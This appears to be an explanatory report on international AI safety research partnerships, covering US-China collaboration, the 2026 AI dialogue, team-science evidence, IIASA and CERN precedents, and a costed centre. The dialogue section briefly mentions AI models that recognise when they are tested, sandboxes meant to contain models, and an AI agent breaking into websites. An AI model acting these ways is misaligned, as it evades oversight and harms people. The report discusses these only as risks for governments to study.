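People who want to restrict work with Chinese institutions argue that the Chinese state can demand that researchers share what they know. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the government has long encouraged the transfer of civilian technology to the military. An American professor may be right to trust a colleague in Beijing, but that colleague may be unable to refuse a government demand for information.

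There is evidence that American money has supported such links. In *CCP on the Quad* (2024), Republicans on two committees of the US House of Representatives counted more than 8,000 papers published over about a decade with both Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors. More than 2,000 of these had a co-author with direct ties to China's defence research and industry, which makes the Pentagon's funding of them hard to justify.

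The fear of helping a rival also has some historical support. Bucknall and colleagues describe how foreign companies' joint ventures in China significantly boosted the country's technology industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the gap is that small, even a little help could matter.

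But the Microsoft laboratory also produced deep residual networks, a 2015 design that made it much easier to train large neural networks. Researchers everywhere used it, so Americans gained from the laboratory too. The paper count also measures contact rather than damage, and many of those papers presumably involved nothing that a Chinese reader couldn't have learned from the published version.

Those who want to protect cooperation can also point to the harm suspicion does. The US Justice Department presented its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, as a campaign against economic espionage, but it also led to cases against academics over undisclosed ties. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Roughly seven in ten did not feel safe as academic researchers, and about two-thirds were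 worried about collaborating with China. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, but even half those rates would be a serious problem for a country that depends on these scientists. If the policy leads some of them to move to China, they will take far more knowledge with them than a joint paper would share.

There is also a security argument for contact. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They mean talks between governments, but professors also learn about Chinese laboratories by working with them. If American universities cut those ties, the government would lose people who can tell it which Chinese claims to believe.

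Nobody has shown that a joint AI safety paper helped the Chinese military, or that one prevented an accident. Given what is known, it makes sense to restrict work on particular subjects and with military partners, but not all work with China. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would have denied federal science funding to researchers with certain Chinese ties, but the final law left this out. Such a broad rule could have stopped work on verification, where the case for cooperation is strongest and the danger is fairly easy to limit.

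### The US-China dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two countries' leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In December the governments renewed their general agreement on science and technology for five years, but the United States narrowed it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. The agreement therefore gave little help to university projects on AI.

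Talks resumed under President Trump. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026 and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), although the Geneva meeting was more than two years earlier.

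After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both agreements and said it respected the American wording, but kept calling the technology artificial intelligence.

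Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Such a threshold is close to the common definition of an AI incident that Bucknall and colleagues recommend under protocols. Researchers could draft that definition from public cases without seeing secrets.

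Experts at a Brookings Institution event in October wanted modest goals. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to handle models that recognise when they are being tested, and how to build sandboxes (closed environments for running a model) that reliably contain the model. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework because the countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred standards and guidelines. This account comes from *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in making cooperation look practical, but all the speakers it quotes on the subject work at Western institutions.

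On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go beyond a hotline and carry some of the risks of joint evaluation, so the two sides would have to keep to general methods and avoid sharing techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities.

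Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Trump announced that the countries would establish "joint guardrails" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026), but did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. The announcement was a change of tone from September, when he had wanted to leave AI rules as they were. The Chinese account also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

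All this is at most coordination, as Bucknall and colleagues use the term, because the governments have stated common aims but have not made anything together. AsiaOne's account of Shenzhen describes talks between the leaders but no session in which technical staff compared methods. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Universities would have to take part through the governments. China's foreign ministry calls the arrangement an "intergovernmental dialogue" in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and the terms Berkowitz reports don't specify who will attend. Triolo expects the incident channel to need technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutes. That might bring in Chinese academics quickly, because China's counterpart to a safety institute is a network of organisations that includes Tsinghua.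 American academics would more likely need an invitation from their government's testing centre. If officials want outside help, agreeing on a shared definition of an incident would be a sensible first task, since it involves no controlled technology and the channel can't work properly without a shared definition.

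## What makes a partnership work

Most partnerships attempt much more than a small, well-defined task such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. Their founders tend to promise a narrow mandate, funding fixed for several years, shared control, a coordinator with time for the job, access to the systems the partnership studies, and agreed measures of success. Research on scientific teams supports some of these conditions better than others. Little of that research concerns AI, and none of it measures whether a partnership improved safety.

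### A coordinator with time for the job

Good coordination is the best-supported condition for a successful partnership. In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. They examined how investigators coordinated their work and whether each project produced new knowledge, created tools and trained students. Projects with more universities coordinated less and achieved less. The practices that best predicted good results were dividing responsibility for tasks and sharing knowledge among the investigators.

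They then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor acts through another, and found that insufficient coordination explained the weaker results of the multi-university projects. This suggests that adding a university does harm mainly because people coordinate too little to make up for it, and that a project with enough coordination could avoid much of the loss.

An earlier study by the same two researchers, published in 2005, covered 62 NSF projects. It found that spreading a project over several universities caused more trouble than mixing disciplines did, and that meeting in person reduced the disadvantage somewhat.

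These projects were not randomly assigned to one university or several, so harder problems may attract more universities and also produce fewer results. But working across universities can also cause delays. Cummings (2010) lists differences that may make coordination harder, including teaching calendars, ethics reviews, patent agreements and overhead charges. For example, if a team at two universities wants volunteers to try to get dangerous advice from a chatbot, one ethics board might approve the study in three weeks while the other demands a new consent form, leaving half the team waiting. A coordinator can find this out in the first month, while a professor with two courses to teach may not notice until the sixth.

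The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) recommends that funders pay for travel, team-building and staff who aren't scientists. It also suggests a team charter, systematic project management and regular discussions of what went badly. According to the 2025 report, its 2015 predecessor recommended that funders require a collaboration plan in every team proposal, and that teams spread across several sites consider giving some tasks to semi-independent units at each site. Much of this advice comes from research on teams outside science, and the report's committee acknowledges that evidence on science teams is limited.

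Funders can also reduce the work that needs coordinating. The EU now gives some projects a lump sum without requiring financial reports. This could cut recipients' administrative costs by 14% to 30%, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *For every euro invested Horizon Europe generates up to €11*, though the estimate comes from the programme's own evaluation.

### What distance does to a team

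*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020. It classed a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it but not the work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if they cited both. The share of disruptive papers was 28% for teams in one city and 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

Most of that gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues accounted for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors, leaving figures of 20.4% and 19.5%. A difference of 0.9 percentage points is too small to justify a university turning down a good foreign partner.

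Their evidence on who does what matters more. Using scientists' own statements of their contributions to papers in four journals, they found that the same scientist helped conceive the research 63% of the time in a local team and 51% in a remote one. Status also mattered in remote teams, where two authors with similar citation counts conceived the research together 33% of the time, compared with 23% when one had far more citations. In local teams, the gap in citations had almost no effect.

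Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, also found that remote work had reduced breakthroughs on average, but that the effect faded from the 2010s and then turned positive. Frey worked on both papers, so the difference in findings isn't a dispute between rival research groups. Better remote-work tools may have solved part of the problem. The sensible approach for an AI safety centre with two sites is to choose the research questions in person, with junior staff present, and then do much of the technical work remotely.

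### Money for several years

Short grants start partnerships more reliably than they sustain them. The German-Israeli Foundation pays for joint projects that typically last three years. *Bi-National Academic Funding and Collaboration Dynamics* (Bengiat, Lazebnik and colleagues, 2025) covers 642 of its grants. In 413 of them, the German and Israeli recipients had not published together in the previous ten years, and 255 of those teams (62%) published together during the grant or the two years after it. Joint publishing peaked four years after the award, when 45% of the teams that ever published together did so. By the sixteenth year, the rate had fallen to about 5%.

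Bengiat and colleagues conclude that the grants rarely produce lasting partnerships, but in their data, 297 of the 451 teams that published together during the grant period (66%) did so again afterwards. Some of the later papers may only report leftover results. Still, a partnership that fades over a decade hasn't necessarily failed, since scientists change subjects and retire. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these teams would have formed or broken up without the foundation.

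Britain's Fund for International Collaboration (FIC) offers some evidence on what keeps partnerships going. It spent £160 million on programmes with funders in 26 countries, but in 2022 the government announced that it would not continue the fund. *Evaluation of the Fund for International Collaboration (FIC)* (Rosemberg and Brown, 2025) nevertheless found that 73% of the British participants whose projects had ended were continuing the relationship through further grants, nearly double the rate among unsuccessful applicants.

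But the relationships between the funders survived largely because another source of funding became available. Seven of the eight follow-up programmes the evaluators describe drew on FIC's successor. A relationship between two research agencies is useful mainly when there is funding to support it.

A five-year grant is a reasonable minimum for a new centre. The funder should decide on renewal by the end of the fourth year, because postdoctoral researchers start looking for jobs about a year before their contracts end, and the best ones leave first. Bengiat and colleagues suggest consecutive grants, joint centres and student exchanges to make ties last, but their study did not test them.

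### A narrow mandate and shared control

There is less evidence that a narrow mandate helps. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) notes that international projects often lack clear goals and struggle to define their expected results. This fits the experience of GPAI, where experts and governments disagreed about whether to recommend policy. However, none of this research compares otherwise similar partnerships whose mandates differ in breadth. A mandate can also be too narrow. A centre whose only mandate in 2023 was to test chatbots for biased answers would have had little to offer when companies began selling agents.

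The evidence for shared control is somewhat better. Rosemberg and Brown conclude that when both sides pay, partnerships are more equitable and programmes are stronger and larger. FIC's partners added £211 million to Britain's £160 million. When one side provides all the money, the benefits can be uneven. A UK government review of international research found that aid-funded projects didn't always benefit the Global South and the North equally.

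Votes on a board don't by themselves give a partner control over the research. If a laboratory in Accra has half the seats but its researchers only label data for a better-known group in California, the Californians control the research. Lin and colleagues' findings suggest that distance makes this division of work more likely. The weaker partner should lead some projects and hold its own budget for them.

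### Soviet and Western scientists at Laxenburg

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is the closest precedent for joint research between rival powers. President Lyndon Johnson sent McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to explore the idea with the Soviets in 1966. Scientific organisations from 12 countries in East and West signed the charter in October 1972. Austria provided a restored palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna, for a symbolic rent.

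The members of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) were academies of science and similar bodies, not governments, which let scientists from countries with poor diplomatic relations sit on the same council. The American and Soviet academies paid equal dues, which were much higher than the other members'. The first director, Howard Raiffa, was American, and the first chairman of the council, Jermen Gvishiani, was Soviet. Researchers worked on civilian problems that both sides had, such as energy, water and pollution.

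The results were mixed. IIASA's largest early project, a study of the world's energy future, was unsound even though scientists from rival countries had agreed on it. The study involved more than 100 scientists and took most of a decade, but in 1984 Bill Keepin, who had worked at the institute, and Brian Wynne showed in *Nature* that its scenarios depended almost entirely on the assumptions the modellers had put in.

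A narrower project did much better. IIASA built a computer model called RAINS that linked each European country's emissions to the acid rain falling on its neighbours and estimated the cost of cutting those emissions. Negotiators used it to work out different limits for different countries in the 1994 Oslo Protocol on sulphur. Each government could test its own proposal in the model, and none had to rely on a tool that a rival had built alone.

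Politics still nearly ended the institute. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration withdrew US government support, partly because it feared the Soviets were using IIASA to acquire Western technology. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the US membership with private money, so Americans could keep taking part. This would have been harder if IIASA's members had been governments.

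AI safety could borrow the equal dues, the neutral host, the split leadership and the use of academies. A shared model for estimating how much computing a training run used might play the role that RAINS did. But six years of negotiation would outlast several generations of AI systems. Sulphur was also easier to study, because any country could measure it in the air and no company owned it.

### CERN and the problem of access

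CERN, near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states, and its budget now exceeds a billion Swiss francs a year. Members pay according to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. These rules settled in advance many of the arguments about money and secrecy that can delay a new institution.

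CERN's experiments discovered the W and Z particles in 1983 and the Higgs boson in 2012, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there. The laboratory builds and runs the accelerators, while large teams from universities design and run the experiments. In ATLAS, one of the two experiments that found the Higgs, more than 100 institutions could divide up the work on a single detector because everyone knew the dimensions and performance each part needed. Cummings and Kiesler found this kind of division of responsibility useful, and ATLAS applied it on a very large scale.

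CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War but didn't need Soviet money or consent to operate. In November 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it ended its cooperation with Russia and continued operating. But a partnership to verify an agreement between the United States and China would lose its purpose if either country left.

CERN's income-based dues, equal votes and clear specifications for each partner's work would all suit AI safety. Its publication rule would suit verification but not biological tests. The main reason CERN exists does not apply well to AI safety. Physicists needed one machine that no European country wanted to pay for alone, and they could use it once it was built. AI safety researchers often need to study models that belong to companies, and a shared cluster wouldn't give them that access.

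Access to facilities and skills has to come first. Rosemberg and Brown report that FIC gave some British teams facilities and skills that were critical to their research and that they couldn't find at home. An AI safety centre should get a written agreement for similar access before it hires anyone. The agreement should cover which model versions its researchers may use, how long they may use them, and what they may publish. If no company will agree, the founders should choose a question they can answer with public models.

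### How to tell whether it worked

Evaluators usually estimate what a partnership added by comparing applicants who won funding with those who narrowly missed it. If both groups were measured before and after the award, the estimated effect is the change in the winners' results minus the change in the near-misses' results.

Comparing grant winners with people who never applied would overstate the effect of the grant. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) found that scientists who entered a Swiss funding competition went on to publish more and widen their networks whether or not they won. Winning made them more likely to write papers with their co-applicants, but didn't make them more productive individually. *Getting off to a flying start*, by the Dutch economic research agency CPB, compared young researchers who narrowly won a grant to work abroad with those who narrowly missed one, and found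 no significant difference over five years in their publications, citations or number of co-authors.

Surveys can help establish which work depended on the money. A majority of FIC's participants said that without the fund they would have dropped their project or gone ahead with fewer or no foreign partners. Winners have an obvious reason to say this, so the more persuasive evidence comes from unsuccessful applicants, 60% of whom still hadn't been able to continue their projects a year later. The other 40% presumably had, so a funder would overstate its effect if it claimed credit for everything its winners produced. Only 14% of the people approached answered the final surveys, and Rosemberg and Brown say that their comparisons don't establish cause.

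A single centre has no group of narrowly rejected bids to compare itself with, and a comparison with one losing bid would prove little. But before the award, it can ask each partner to write down what it will do if the bid fails. Later, it can identify specific users of its work. If the centre produces a better way to check an AI judge's scores in Swahili, for example, the evaluator should find out which institute adopted it. The evaluator should then ask that institute, rather than the centre, what it did before, whether its staff changed any verdict because of the new method, and whether they still use it a year later, because the centre has an interest in the result.

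Counts of partners, events and reports are easy to collect but are poor measures of a partnership's success. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) finds that scientists' career records fit better with productive people attracting co-authors than with co-authors making people productive. Other research, including a study of economists, has found that co-authors do make people more productive, so collaboration may still help. But a long list of partners could simply mean that a centre hired people who were already successful.

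Montreal's count also gives every partner equal weight. Events can lead researchers to write together without increasing the number of papers, as the cancelled political science conference suggested. A centre can also raise its number of reports by splitting one into two.

Citations are harder to manipulate, but they can also mislead. *Co-evolution of the global research collaboration network and the performance of nations* (2026) cites research suggesting that international collaboration attracts more citations but produces more conventional work. Direct measures of collaboration also need careful reading. Only 57% of the papers from FIC-funded projects had an author in one of the fund's priority countries.

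The timing of an evaluation also matters. A centre that commissions its first evaluation in year five will mostly interview the people who haven't left. FIC's evaluators began in 2020, while the programmes were still running, and collected baselines that nobody could have reconstructed in 2024. They found that people became harder to reach as projects closed, and they recommend doing most of the evaluation early.

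### A two-university safety centre, costed

A hypothetical centre has sites at two European universities and a single task, such as finding out when AI judges fail in languages other than English. The universities already pay the two professors who lead it. A grant pays for four postdoctoral researchers, four doctoral students and two engineers, split evenly between the sites.

In 2023 and 2024, the EU's published standard pay rates for its Marie Skłodowska-Curie research fellowships were €5,080 a month for a postdoctoral researcher and €3,400 for a doctoral student, including the employer's taxes, plus €600 a month each for moving abroad. That comes to €68,160 and €48,000 a year before adjustment for local living costs. The example assumes €85,000 a year for an engineer.

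Several cloud companies rented out NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, for about $3 an hour in 2025. Renting sixteen H100s for half the hours in a year would cost about $210,000, or roughly €180,000. That is enough computing power for experiments on public models, but far too little to train a leading one. Another €30,000 a year pays for using private models.

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
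| Postdoctoral researchers | €1,363,200 |
| Doctoral students | €960,000 |
| Engineers | €850,000 |
| Computing and use of private models | €1,050,000 |
| Coordination | €804,000 |
| Independent evaluation | €150,000 |
| University overheads, at the EU's flat rate of 25% | €1,294,300 |
| **Total** | **€6,471,500** |

Pay and prices that rose by 3% a year would bring the total to about €6.9 million.

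A full-time coordinator costs €400,000, half of the coordination money. A half-time administrator at the second university costs €150,000, long stays at the other site €120,000, two meetings of the whole team each year €84,000, and legal agreements and security checks €50,000. Together, these costs make up between 15% and 16% of the budget before overheads. The true share is higher because researchers also spend time on joint calls and shared documents. If that takes half a day a week, the share rises to about 22%.

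The €400,000 for the coordinator's salary could instead pay a postdoctoral researcher for nearly six years. It is about an eighth of what the centre spends on research staff, so to justify it, the coordinator would have to save each researcher about five hours a week or improve the results by an equivalent amount. That would be hard with only two universities, and a half-time coordinator may be enough if both sites have good administrators.

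Adding a third university increases the number of pairs of institutions to coordinate from one to three, and each institution has its own patent rules and ethics board. Another half-time administrator and perhaps €100,000 for travel and legal work would cost as much as employing a postdoctoral researcher for three and a half years. To justify that expense, the third partner would need to bring something the first two can't get otherwise, such as fluent Telugu speakers or permission to test a company's unreleased model.
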